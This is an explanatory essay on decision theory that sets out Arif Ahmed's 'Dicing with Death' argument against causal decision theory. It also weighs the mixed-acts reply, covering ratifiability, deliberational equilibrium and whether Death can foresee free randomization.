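# The mixed-acts reply to Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" argument against causal decision theory

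## Ahmed's case and why causal decision theory refuses the coin

"Dicing with Death" is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people can best serve their own ends. The philosopher Arif Ahmed published it in *Analysis* in 2014 as a counterexample to causal decision theory (CDT). Roughly, CDT favours the act that does most to bring about what a person wants, and ignores what the act merely indicates about matters beyond their control. Ahmed imagines that someone is being hunted by Death, who predicts human choices very well but cannot predict a certain coin. A merchant is selling tosses of that coin, and buying one seems to cut the chance of dying from near certainty to one half. CDT forbids the purchase at any price above zero, and Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. Some defenders of CDT give the mixed-acts reply, which is that the person can already randomize for free,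 so the coin adds nothing worth paying for.

### Credence, utility and the two theories

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the acts available to a person, the possible states of the world that the person can't control, and the outcome of each act in each state. The person has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. They also assign each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much they want it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state that yields it. CDT and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), agree on all of this but disagree about which probability to use in the calculation.

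EDT uses conditional probabilities. Where *a* is an act, *s* a state and u(a, s) the utility of doing *a* in *s*, it ranks acts by

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s).

Here P(s | a) is the person's credence in *s* on the supposition that they do *a*. Supposing *a* can change the person's credence in *s* even when *a* has no influence on *s*. In an example from *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018), carrying an umbrella does not cause rain, but rain is more likely on the supposition that one is carrying an umbrella. Ahmed favours EDT, which he sums up in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) as advice to think about what decisions reveal, not what they cause.

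CDT ranks acts by

U(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s),

with the same credence P(s) for every act. The states therefore have to be ones that no available act can influence. CDT holds the person's credences about them fixed while comparing the acts, so an act gets no credit for being a good sign.

The two formulas give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if he predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that the chooser would also take a second box, which holds $100. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Lu calculates an evidential value of $990,000 for taking one box and $10,100 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, because the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way the second box adds $100. The chooser can reach that verdict without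 any opinion about what the closed box contains. Death's victims run into trouble because they do need an opinion about where Death is.

### Death in Damascus

Ahmed built his case on one that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, in one of the founding papers of CDT. Armendt (2019) quotes it in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. The tale is much older than Gibbard and Harper's paper. Somerset Maugham used it in his play *Sheppey* (1933), and Armendt dates the earliest versions to the ninth century or before.

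Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. The book lists a city for each person and day, and the person dies if and only if it lists the city where they actually are. Death writes the book weeks in advance, using highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this, so he would treat his presence in either city as strong evidence that the book lists that city.

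Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let p be the man's credence that his appointment is in Damascus. By CDT's formula, going to Aleppo is worth 10p and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − p). CDT therefore recommends Aleppo when p is above one half and Damascus when it is below, which means going where Death is less likely to be.

The difficulty is that p changes as the man makes up his mind. Suppose Death's predictions are right 99% of the time and the man begins with p = 0.7. Aleppo is then worth 7 to him and Damascus 3, so he settles on Aleppo. But once he is sure that he will go there, he must think Death very probably predicted it. His p drops to 0.01, so Aleppo is now worth 0.1 and Damascus 9.9. If he then becomes sure that he will stay in Damascus, p rises to 0.99 and the two values swap. Armendt describes the same cycle.

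Decision theorists call an act ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent is sure he will perform it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but going to either city is not. The pressure to switch disappears only at p = 1/2, where each city is worth 5 and CDT gives the man no reason to prefer one to the other. Even then, whichever city he heads for, learning that he is heading there gives him a reason to prefer the other.

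### The merchant's coin

Ahmed keeps Death's appointment book and adds a merchant. Lu paraphrases the story and reproduces Ahmed's payoff table. In Lu's version, the merchant offers a traveller the result of a fair coin toss for a small fee, Δ. If she buys it, she goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death has already chosen his city and cannot change it. He reliably predicts people's choices, including whether the traveller will buy, but the coin is indeterministic and he cannot predict how it will land.

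Her payoffs depend on which city Death has fixed on and on how the coin falls:

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

One might object to the columns because the coin doesn't land heads or tails unless the traveller buys it. Lu answers that the merchant can flip it anyway. Splitting each of Death's two locations into a heads case and a tails case also doesn't change the CDT value of going to either city, so the layout of the table does not bias the result.

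Now let p again be the credence that Death is in Damascus. Death cannot foresee the coin, so his whereabouts are no guide to how it lands. From left to right, then, the four columns have credences (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2, p/2 and p/2, and CDT's formula gives

U(Aleppo) = 10p

U(Damascus) = 10(1 − p)

U(coin) = 10 · [(1 − p)/2 + p/2] − Δ = 5 − Δ.

The values of the two cities add up to 10 whatever p is, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. The coin is worth less than 5 for any positive fee, so at least one of the pure acts (going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus, chosen directly) is always worth more than the coin. At p = 0.7 and a fee of 0.1, for instance, Aleppo is worth 7, Damascus 3 and the coin 4.9. The coin comes closest at p = 1/2, where each city is worth 5 and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee.

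Causal decision theory refuses the coin because a fair coin that picks between two options is worth the average of the two, which is never higher than the larger value. The fee then lowers the coin's value below that average. If the merchant charged nothing, the coin would tie with both cities at p = 1/2 and be worth less than one of them at any other value of p.

CDT ranks the coin below at least one of the cities whether Death is infallible or barely better than a guesser, because the proof assumes nothing about his accuracy. The result also holds at every stage of the traveller's deliberation, because it holds for every value of p, including the value she has once she is certain that she will buy the coin. The coin is therefore no more ratifiable than the cities. A traveller about to pay for it would calculate that she could go straight to one of the cities, face a risk no worse than the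 coin's, and keep her money.

### What an evidential decision theorist would pay

Under EDT, the value of choosing a city directly depends heavily on Death's accuracy. Let r be the probability that Death has correctly foreseen a direct choice of city, and let it be the same for both cities. Given that the traveller goes to Aleppo, she survives only if Death predicted wrongly, so V(Aleppo) = 10(1 − r). Damascus has the same value. The coin is worth 5 − Δ, as it was under CDT. This value does not depend on what Death does when he foresees a purchase, because a fair toss that he cannot predict gives her a half chance of avoiding him wherever he is waiting.

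EDT accordingly ranks the coin first whenever 5 − Δ is greater than 10(1 − r), which rearranges to

Δ < 10(r − 1/2).

With an infallible Death, r = 1, going to either city is worth nothing, and the traveller should pay any fee below 5, which is half of what her life is worth to her and far more than the small fee in the story. Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, a blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, stresses that according to EDT, randomizing is rational even when the fee is quite significant.

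EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is much less reliable. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow replaces the cities with two vials, one of poison and one of water, and replaces Death with an evil genius. She puts the poison in whichever vial she predicts the victim will drink, and she is right 60% of the time. For a pittance, the victim can choose the vial by tossing a coin. With r = 0.6, choosing a vial directly is worth 4 and tossing the coin is worth 5 − Δ, so EDT recommends paying any fee below 1, a tenth of the value of a life. Gallow describes the natural thought that the coin raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which is surely worth a pittance. CDT still forbids paying for the coin. The same disagreement arises with any predictor who does better than chance, provided the fee is small enough.

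CDT could rank both cities below the coin only if the traveller had a credence above one half that Death is in Aleppo and also a credence above one half that he is in Damascus, which would be incoherent. EDT can rank both cities below the coin because it evaluates each city under a separate supposition. If she goes to Aleppo, Death is probably there, and if she stays in Damascus, he is probably there. The coin is the only option that does not make it probable, on EDT's evaluation, that she will meet Death.

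### The argument against CDT

Lu spells out Ahmed's reasoning as an argument with three premises, which in slightly strengthened form run as follows:

1. CDT forbids buying the coin.
2. Buying the coin is the uniquely rational thing to do.
3. A theory that forbids the uniquely rational act is not the correct theory of rational choice.

It follows that CDT is not the correct theory.

The first premise is secure for the table above. Lu, who defends CDT, accepts it and disputes the other two. Lu says only that CDT does not recommend the coin, but the proof supports the stronger claim that CDT forbids it, since some city is strictly better at every credence. A defender of CDT therefore has to hold that paying for the coin is a mistake, even when the fee is a penny and Death is nearly infallible. If CDT merely failed to recommend the coin, its defender could say that buying and refusing are both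 reasonable. The strict ranking also lets Ahmed weaken his second premise, because if buying the coin is even permissible, a theory that forbids it is wrong.

According to later authors, Ahmed supports the second premise by comparing how people fare. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018), which sets the fee at $1, cites the passage in which half of those who buy the coin survive and nearly all of those who don't die. According to Schwarz, Ahmed takes it to be obvious that randomizing is the rational choice.

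Causal decision theorists have faced a similar objection over Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box tend to end up rich and critics have long asked CDT's followers why they aren't rich too. The usual answer, which Lu credits to the philosopher James Joyce, is that the comparison is unfair because the two groups had different sums in front of them. Most of those who took both boxes faced an empty closed box and could never have had the million. As it stands, that answer does not carry over to Ahmed's case, because every traveller, whether or not they buy the coin, has one safe city and one fatal city to choose from, and those who refuse the coin mostly go to the fatal one.

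A causal decision theorist can reply that the coin does nothing for the traveller once she is on the road. Greene observes that going to Damascus after looking at the coin has, at first sight, the same causal consequences as going there without looking, apart from the lost dollar. In both cases she lives if Death is in Aleppo and dies if he is in Damascus. Greene infers that anyone who holds that paying is rational may have to deny that the causal efficacy of acts determines what is rational. Ahmed would gladly deny it, but a causal decision theorist has reason to re-examine the second premise, particularly its assumption that the three rows of the table are the traveller's only options. If she can randomize for free, she has a fourth option, and its value depends on whether Death can foresee the result.

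## The reply that free mixed acts make the coin worthless

Ahmed's payoff table has no row for leaving the choice of city to chance without paying. Leaving the choice to chance is called a mixed act, because it gives each pure act a set probability. If the traveller can perform a mixed act for free, and Death can't foresee its result any better than he can foresee the merchant's coin, then the coin is worth nothing to her. Causal decision theorists already had the ideas needed for this reply almost thirty years before Ahmed's paper.

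### Harper's ratifiable mixtures

Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986) treats Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists have long held that a player in such a game may need to randomize, since an opponent who anticipates a definite choice can exploit it. Harper sets the utility of meeting Death at −100 and of a reprieve at 0, so a man who goes to each city with probability one half has an expected utility of −50 wherever Death is waiting. On the scale used above, where survival is worth 10 and death 0, the same mixture is worth 5.

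The argument that he ought to choose this mixture rests on ratifiability. Write U_A for expected utility calculated with the credences the agent would have once sure of doing A. An act A is then ratifiable if and only if

U_A(A) ≥ U_A(A′) for every available act A′.

Harper proposed that a rational agent chooses only among ratifiable acts and, if there are several, takes the one with the highest utility by the ordinary CDT formula. As noted, neither choice of city is ratifiable.

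The fair mixture does pass. Suppose the traveller is sure that she will perform it and that Death has foreseen this much. Death has the same chance of catching her in either city, so her credence that he is in Damascus is one half. Aleppo, Damascus and the free mixture are then all worth 5, and the merchant's coin is worth 5 − Δ. No option is worth more than the mixture, so she has no reason to abandon it. A lopsided mixture would fail. If she planned to go to Aleppo with probability 0.6, and Death therefore waited in Aleppo, her plan would be worth 4 and staying in Damascus would be worth 10.

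This result assumes, as Harper states outright, that Death can predict which mixture an agent chooses but not its outcome, whether the chance device is a coin or something in the agent's head. It also assumes that, given the fair mixture, the agent's credence that Death is in each city is one half. If she thought that Death always waits in Damascus for people who randomize, Aleppo would be worth 10 to her and the mixture would no longer be ratifiable. Lu makes the matching assumption about people who buy the coin, reasoning that Death can do no better against them than to pick a city at random.

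Harper's rule can conflict with maximizing expected utility. A traveller who is 70% confident that Death is in Damascus values Aleppo at 7 and the fair mixture at 5, yet the rule requires her to mix. Harper called this feature of his proposal radical but defended it, arguing that committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

He also used a shell game devised by the philosopher Brian Skyrms to argue that a ratifiability requirement is much more plausible for agents who can randomize than for agents who can't. A very good predictor puts ten cents under shell 1 if he expects the player to choose it. If he expects shell 2, he puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3, and if he expects shell 3, he puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. The only ratifiable pure act is to take shell 1 for ten cents, which looks like a poor recommendation. But if mixtures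 are allowed, choosing shell 2 with probability two thirds and shell 3 with probability one third is also ratifiable, and its expected payoff is about $73.

### How deliberation settles at one half

Skyrms also supplied a second route to the fair mixture, a theory of how an agent's credences change while she deliberates. She starts with a credence in each available act, and those credences affect where she thinks Death is. She works out what each act is worth and compares it with the status quo, which is the average value of the acts weighted by her credences that she will perform them. She then becomes somewhat more confident that she will perform the acts worth more than the status quo, revises her opinion about where Death is to match, and calculates again. She has reached a deliberational equilibrium when another round would not change her credences.

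Many updating rules fit this description. A simple one multiplies the credence in each act by the act's value and divides by the status quo. Suppose the fee is 0.1 and the traveller starts with a 20% credence that she will go to Aleppo, 60% that she will stay in Damascus and 20% that she will buy the coin. She regards Death as practically infallible about direct choices and as equally likely to be in either city if she buys the coin. Her credence that Death is in Damascus is therefore 60% plus half of 20%, or 70%.

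In the first round, Aleppo is worth 7, Damascus 3 and the coin 4.9, so the status quo is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.9 = 4.18. Her credence in going to Aleppo rises to 20% × 7/4.18, or 33.5%, and her credence in staying in Damascus falls to 43.1%. Her credence in using the coin rises to 23.4%, because the coin is still worth more than the status quo. The run continues as follows, with the coin worth 4.9 throughout.

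| Rounds completed | Will go to Aleppo | Will stay in Damascus | Will buy the coin | Death is in Damascus | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 70% | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 43.1% | 23.4% | 54.8% | 5.48 | 4.52 |
| 2 | 37.2% | 39.5% | 23.3% | 51.1% | 5.11 | 4.89 |
| 100 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 300 | 50.0% | 50.0% | under 0.1% | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

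The probabilities of choosing the two cities become equal within a few rounds. The probability of choosing the coin falls much more slowly, because the coin is only 0.1 worse than either city, but it never rises again.

Lu sketches a proof that at the only equilibrium, the agent has credence one half in going to Aleppo, one half in going to Damascus and zero in buying the coin. At an equilibrium, no act can be worth more than the status quo, or the agent's credence in it would still be rising. Since the status quo is an average of the acts' values, weighted by her credences, every act in which she has any credence must be tied for best. The coin is always worth less than at least one city, so her credence in buying it must be zero. She can't be certain of either city, because the other would then look better. She must therefore have some credence in both, and they tie only when she thinks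 Death equally likely to be in each.

Armendt argues that she should go through all this before acting because a rational choice should draw on all the relevant beliefs one has at the time, and her own inclinations are evidence about Death. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, appealed instead to what he called Piaf's maxim, the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Joyce (2012) also held that an agent should deliberate to equilibrium, but he let her perform any of the acts that tie there.

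Harper drew the stronger conclusion that a person whose reasoning keeps returning her to one half has become a chance device. If something forced her to choose at that moment, or if she chose on a whim, she would have an objective chance of one half of going to each city, and so would be performing the fair mixture without a coin.

### A penny of one's own

Lu uses these results to reply to Ahmed. If the traveller can reason herself into being a chance device, she doesn't need to pay someone else for randomness, and CDT correctly recommends refusing the offer. Lu sees no principled reason why such an internal device should be impossible, but the reply doesn't depend on one, because the traveller could flip the penny herself instead of giving it to the merchant.

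The table is missing a row for a free fair toss. Whether Death is in Aleppo or Damascus, that toss has an expected value of 5, and the merchant's toss has an expected value of 5 − Δ. The merchant's coin is therefore worse by the amount of the fee, whatever the traveller believes about where Death is, before or after deliberation. Lu notes that, in game-theoretic terms, the free mixture strictly dominates the coin.

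EDT gives the same result. If the traveller flips her own penny and Death cannot foresee the result, she has an even chance of survival, so V(penny) = 5, while V(coin) is still 5 − Δ. An evidential decision theorist who would have paid almost 5 for the coin should pay nothing once she has a penny to flip. Ahmed's second premise, that buying the coin is uniquely rational, is then false according to the theory he favours, and so is the weaker premise that buying is permissible.

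The theories no longer disagree about the coin, but they may still disagree about the penny. If Death is very reliable, EDT ranks flipping the penny far above going straight to either city. The reply shows that CDT handles the case well only if CDT also recommends flipping the penny.

### Why ordinary CDT never requires a toss

Ordinary CDT, without Harper's rule or any demand for equilibrium, gives no such instruction. Let M be a free mixed act that sends the traveller to Aleppo with probability q, and suppose that its result is independent of where Death is. With p as her credence that he is in Damascus, CDT values M at

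U(M) = q · 10p + (1 − q) · 10(1 − p),

which is the weighted average of the values of the two cities. Like the merchant's coin at a fee of zero, a free toss can therefore tie with the better city but never beat it. CDT permits the toss at p = 1/2, without preferring it, and forbids it at any other value of p.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, finds the same pattern throughout classical decision theory. An agent may randomize among options when she is indifferent between them, but she never has to. Zollman connects this with the value of information. Tossing a coin means choosing to know less about one's own act, and classical theory never gives an agent a reason to seek ignorance. In Death in Damascus, he adds, the toss is attractive because it makes the traveller unpredictable to Death, not because it leaves her ignorant of her own act. She would be just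 as happy to go to Aleppo for certain if Death could not foresee it. CDT can't count that unpredictability as an advantage once Death has made the prediction, because nothing she does now can change it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, support this point with another case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, he must give at least one box a 50% or higher chance of containing the money. By CDT's formula, that box is worth at least $0.50 more than it costs, so he buys it, and he loses $0.25 on average.

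Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that giving the buyer a coin the seller can't predict may not protect him, because a causal decision theorist never strictly prefers to use it. He considers randomizing only when he is indifferent between the boxes, and CDT lets him break ties in other ways, such as by alphabetical order. A traveller who broke ties alphabetically would go to Aleppo, and Death could easily have predicted it. If she knew she broke ties this way, she would expect Death in Aleppo and prefer Damascus, so she would no longer be indifferent.

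Their second worry is that a small extra attraction to one option may prevent a tie. Harper imagined a man who would enjoy visiting his mother in Damascus. If the visit is worth 0.5, then at p = 1/2 staying is worth 5.5 and going to Aleppo is worth 5, so ordinary CDT forbids a toss. Deliberation to equilibrium restores the tie. Because staying looks better, the man grows more confident that he will stay, and hence that Death is in Damascus, until p reaches 0.525 and both cities are worth 5.25.

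How much the reply needs beyond the CDT formula depends on what it is meant to establish. The formula alone shows that the merchant's coin is a bad purchase for someone who has a free one. If the traveller must also deliberate to equilibrium, CDT is guaranteed to permit the free toss. Only something like Harper's rule makes the toss obligatory, because the fair mixture is ratifiable and going straight to either city is not. Without such a rule, Ahmed can drop the merchant from his story and object that CDT lets the traveller ride straight to Aleppo, and almost certainly to her death, when she could have tossed a coin for free.

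The rule has problems of its own. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. A buyer who is sure he will randomize expects empty boxes and would rather buy nothing. If he is sure he will buy nothing, he expects full boxes and would rather buy one. No act, pure or mixed, is ratifiable. Harper had already said that CDT makes no recommendation in such cases, which he regarded as pathological. This is a serious limitation for a general theory of choice, but it gives little support to Ahmed's example. If Death punished all randomizing, he would also punish people who used the merchant's coin, and EDT would no longer have grounds to recommend buying it.

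### When a mixture is not worth the average

Plommer (2015) attacks the averaging formula itself in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, beginning with a bet about two pets, Tom and Tim. They are brothers, so they are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. Now suppose you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom turns out to be a dog. Averaging the two fair bets suggests that this arrangement is also fair, yet you are certain to lose $100. Averaging fails here because Tom's species, which determines your bet, is correlated with Tim's, which determines whether you win.

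A mixed act has the same structure if the predictor can foresee its result. In Plommer's main example, a game-show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees the contestant will not open, and box A pays an extra $10 in any case. Deliberation settles at a probability of 11/20 for box A, where each box is worth $55. The mixture itself is worth only $5.50, not the $55 that averaging would give. A host who foresees which box the contestant will actually open never pays out the $100, so the contestant has only an 11/20 chance of $10. Once the contestant settles on the mixture, opening either box for certain looks far better, so the mixture is unratifiable. Plommer proves that the same is true of every other mixture in the example.

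The same calculation would defeat the reply to Ahmed if an infallible Death could foresee how the traveller's penny will land. Once the traveller was sure she would toss the penny, she would have to value the toss at 0 and each city at 5. EDT would also value the toss at 0, and would again recommend the merchant's coin.

Harper's assumption about what Death can predict blocks this objection, as Plommer accepts. If a predictor foresees only the probabilities, the result of the mixture is independent of what the predictor has done, so averaging is correct and a ratifiable mixture exists. Plommer objects instead to Arntzenius, whose theory applies the average without that restriction. On Harper's assumption, the fair mixture remains acceptable after the toss. If the traveller sees heads, she learns that she is going to Aleppo but nothing about where Death is, so she still gives each city a value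 of 5 and has no reason to change her destination.

### Changing the problem

The reply may still answer a different question from Ahmed's. Armendt thinks that tossing a coin may be a good idea for the man in the original Death in Damascus, and he regards a ban or a penalty on mixed acts as a restriction imposed from outside. But he also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it and then solving the altered problem. Ahmed's table has three rows, so showing that CDT does well when a fourth is added does not settle whether it does well in Ahmed's problem.

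Lu fairly answers that Ahmed never stated the restriction he placed on the traveller. As Lu tells the story, nothing prevents her from tossing the money she was about to spend, and a reader may well wonder why she doesn't. But adding a sentence can usually repair such an omission. Ahmed would have to say that Death can foresee how her own penny will land and how her deliberation will end, but not how the merchant's coin will land.

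## Whether Death can foresee a free mixed act

Anyone who accepts Ahmed's argument can reply that Death foresees free mixed acts too. In the story, he foresees where people will go unless they use the merchant's coin. So if the traveller flips her own penny, he knows how it will land, and if her reasoning leaves her torn between the cities, he knows which one she will go to. In both cases he will already be waiting there, and she can avoid being predicted only by paying the fee for the merchant's coin.

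### What Ahmed assumes

Schwarz says in *Dicing with death* that Ahmed assumes Death can predict whatever breaks a tie in the traveller's mind, but not the coin. He adds that in footnote 5 of his 2014 paper, Ahmed mentions the deliberational reply, on which CDT leaves the traveller evenly undecided between the cities, but presents it as an alternative to CDT. Schwarz thinks this is misleading because he takes the demand for a stable decision to be part of CDT.

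The assumption fits Ahmed's general picture of choice. In his 2021 book, he says that one distinctive feature of EDT is that it recommends options that "scramble their own signals of bad news". The merchant's coin toss does this, because riding straight to Aleppo is a sign that Death is there and tossing the coin is not. Ahmed also writes that people's decision-making is as subject to external influence as their digestion. He isn't discussing ties there, but someone who accepts this remark should not find it strange that a predictor can foresee how a person will break one.

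Paul Weirich had used a blunter device in 1985, in a version of Death in Damascus where Death penalizes mixing. Ahmed would need a penalty that fell only on free mixing and spared the merchant's customers. Foresight has this selective effect without any extra rule. Let t be the probability that Death has correctly foreseen the result of a free toss. To a traveller who is sure she will make the toss, it is worth

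10(1 − t).

Harper assumes that Death can foresee a mixture but not its outcome. This amounts to setting t = 1/2, which gives the toss the value of 5 that the mixed-acts reply depends on. At t = 1, the toss has a value of 0.

The merchant can offer something better than the free toss even if Death is fallible, because the free toss is worth less than 5 whenever t is above one half. Gallow similarly assumes that a victim who picks between the two vials for no reason is 60% likely to drink the poison, just as if she had chosen deliberately.

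### Schwarz's four combinations

Schwarz separates Death's ability to foresee the coin from his ability to foresee how indecision ends, and works through the four combinations. Schwarz first assumes that a follower of CDT will deliberate until she is evenly undecided between the cities, and that something other than reasoning will then settle where she goes. With survival worth 10, the average payoffs are as follows.

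| What Death can foresee | Following CDT | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | Stay undecided: 5 | Buy the coin: 5 − Δ |
| The coin but not the tie-break | Stay undecided: 5 | Go to Aleppo: 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | Stay undecided: 0 | Buy the coin: 5 − Δ |
| Both | Stay undecided: 0 | Go to either city: 0 |

Schwarz is too hard on EDT when he concludes that the story is a counterexample to EDT, not CDT, whenever Death can't foresee the tie-break. If Death can foresee neither process, EDT recommends the merchant's coin only because the free mixture is missing from the list of options. Once the traveller may toss a penny that Death can't predict, EDT values the toss at 5 and prefers it to the merchant's coin, so followers of both theories average 5. Schwarz could reply that indecision is a state people end up in after deliberating, not an option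 they can choose. But then followers of CDT get their advantage as a by-product of their reasoning, and anyone with a penny can get the same advantage on purpose.

EDT's score of 0 when Death can foresee only the coin is also doubtful. EDT values both cities at 0 in that case, so its follower also has to break a tie. If she breaks it by a process that Death can't foresee, she too survives half the time. She scores 0 if she settles firmly on Aleppo, which EDT permits but does not require.

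Ahmed's argument requires that Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. This is the only one of the four combinations in which the merchant offers something the traveller can't get for free, and the only one in which EDT seems to do better than CDT.

### Is indecision worth 5 or nothing?

On Skyrms's theory of deliberation, the value of being undecided is the weighted average of the acts' values, which is 5 for a traveller evenly divided between the cities. No option is worth more, so she stays undecided until something tips her towards one city, and Death meets her there.

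Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, object to this way of calculating. They imagine Carl, a follower of CDT, who has finished deliberating when someone offers him a truly random coin for a dollar. Carl believes that Death will be wherever he is, so if he has credence q that he will stay in Damascus, he also has credence q that Death is there. Yet he evaluates each city as though Death's location were independent of his own, so he acts as if his chance of survival were the larger of q and 1 − q. That is never below one half, so he concludes that the coin isn't worth a dollar.

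Schwarz, who defends CDT, also denies that indecision is worth the average of the options' values here. If Death foresees how indecision will end, an undecided traveller can be certain that she will die, so her state of indecision is worth 0. He compares this to a case in which indecision causes severe pain, where nobody would value it at the average.

For a penny, the value of 0 follows from CDT's own formula. The traveller can't control either how the penny would land or where Death is, so the states have to specify both. Suppose she is sure that she will toss it and that Death has foreseen the result. She then has credence only in states where the penny sends her to Death's city, and the toss is worth 0 in all of them. This calculation doesn't use an act as evidence about a state. As in Plommer's bet on the two pets, the average leaves out a correlation between two things that she can't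 influence.

Valuing indecision at 0 is awkward for CDT because it leaves deliberation with no stopping point. With an infallible Death and a fee of 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Traveller's state of mind | Value of that state | Aleppo | Damascus | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure she will go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Evenly undecided between the cities | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 60% inclined to buy, 20% to each city | 2.94 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
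| Sure she will buy the coin | 4.9 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |

In each row at least one city is worth more than the state she is in, so she has a reason to move. She would have a reason to move from any other state of mind too, because every state combines some chance of certain death with some chance of using the coin. It is therefore worth at most 5 − Δ, while one of the cities is always worth at least 5. By the same argument, there is no equilibrium whenever Death foresees the traveller's unaided choices and tie-breaks better than chance. This doesn't help the merchant, though, because the coin is still worth less than one of the cities in every row.

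Schwarz returned to the problem in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), and a commenter named Dmitri objected that an equilibrium must exist. Dmitri appealed to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous process of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged. If indecision is a third option and means death wherever Death is waiting, the only equilibrium gives indecision a probability of 0 and each city a probability of one half. But being in that equilibrium seems to be the same as being undecided, so causal decision theory would both require and forbid indecision. Dmitri concluded that a causal decision theorist shouldn't treat indecision as an option.

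Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't an option, but replied that deliberation may still end in it, so a theory that allows this has to take into account the disadvantage of ending undecided. The even split is an equilibrium only if one ignores that disadvantage. This seems right if indecision is a state that causes people to act. One could instead say, with Arntzenius, that an equilibrium concerns only what the traveller should believe she will do. That would preserve the equilibrium, but Schwarz wants decision theory to guide behaviour as well as belief. He also doubts that this interpretation avoids the problem, since Death might have a sister who strikes down anyone who finishes deliberating without knowing what they will do.

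### What CDT could say without an equilibrium

In his earlier post Schwarz accepts that, in the case Ahmed needs, CDT permits no choice and no state of indecision. He finds this awkward but not absurd. To explain why, he supposes that the merchant now demands the traveller's arms in exchange for letting her randomize. If she is fairly confident that she will randomize, she should think that Death's location doesn't depend on a forecast of her route. Going straight to Aleppo then seems to give her a fair chance of surviving with her arms intact. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be. If no option is rational, the objections to the cities don't support choosing the coin.

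His later post sets out several possible responses. Every option may be forbidden, leaving the traveller in a rational dilemma, or decision theory may provide no guidance when there is no equilibrium. What she is permitted to do may be indeterminate. Or CDT may need a backup rule for choosing among unstable states.

To show why such a rule is tempting, Schwarz imagines a case in which no coin is for sale and Death is always right about how indecision ends but only 60% reliable about straightforward decisions. A person who simply decides on a city has a 40% chance of survival, and one who stays undecided has none. It is natural to say that a person facing this Death should choose a city, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

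If CDT forbids every option, it forbids buying the coin, and Ahmed's premise stands. If CDT gives no verdict, the premise fails, but the traveller gets no advice when her life depends on it. Schwarz notes that a backup rule could rank unstable states by their value, and that deciding to buy the coin would then come first, at 5 − Δ, which is the verdict Ahmed wants. But the value of a state in which the traveller is sure of an act is the expected utility of the act given that she performs it, which is how EDT values acts. A causal decision theorist who adopted this rule would therefore be relying on EDT in a case where the two theories disagree.

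### Pseudo-random and indeterministic coins

The mixed-acts reply exploited Ahmed's silence on whether Death can predict where a traveller who randomizes for free will end up. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) specifies that he can. In its version of the story, Random Coin, life is worth $1,000, going to Aleppo is free and a man called Rhinehart sells an indeterministic coin for $1. Death can only guess how that coin will land, but he perfectly predicts where anyone who doesn't buy it will end up, whether she makes up her mind or flips her own penny.

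Soares and Levinstein do let a follower of CDT flip a mental coin, weighted to match her credences at the end of deliberation. They call the coin pseudo-random, meaning that she can detect no pattern in it beyond how often each side comes up, but Death knows how it will land. They first apply it to a version of Death in Damascus with no seller, in which fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Deliberation settles on a probability of 0.5005 for staying and 0.4995 for fleeing. People who follow the mental coin stay slightly more than half the time and always die, and those who flee also pay a dollar.

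They argue that the mental coin should match her credences because credences ought to be accurate over many cases. Someone who regularly faced such choices and expected to stay 50.05% of the time would be making a mistake if she predictably stayed 90% of the time. But this argument is about frequencies, and a series of choices can have the right frequencies even if Death knows each choice in advance.

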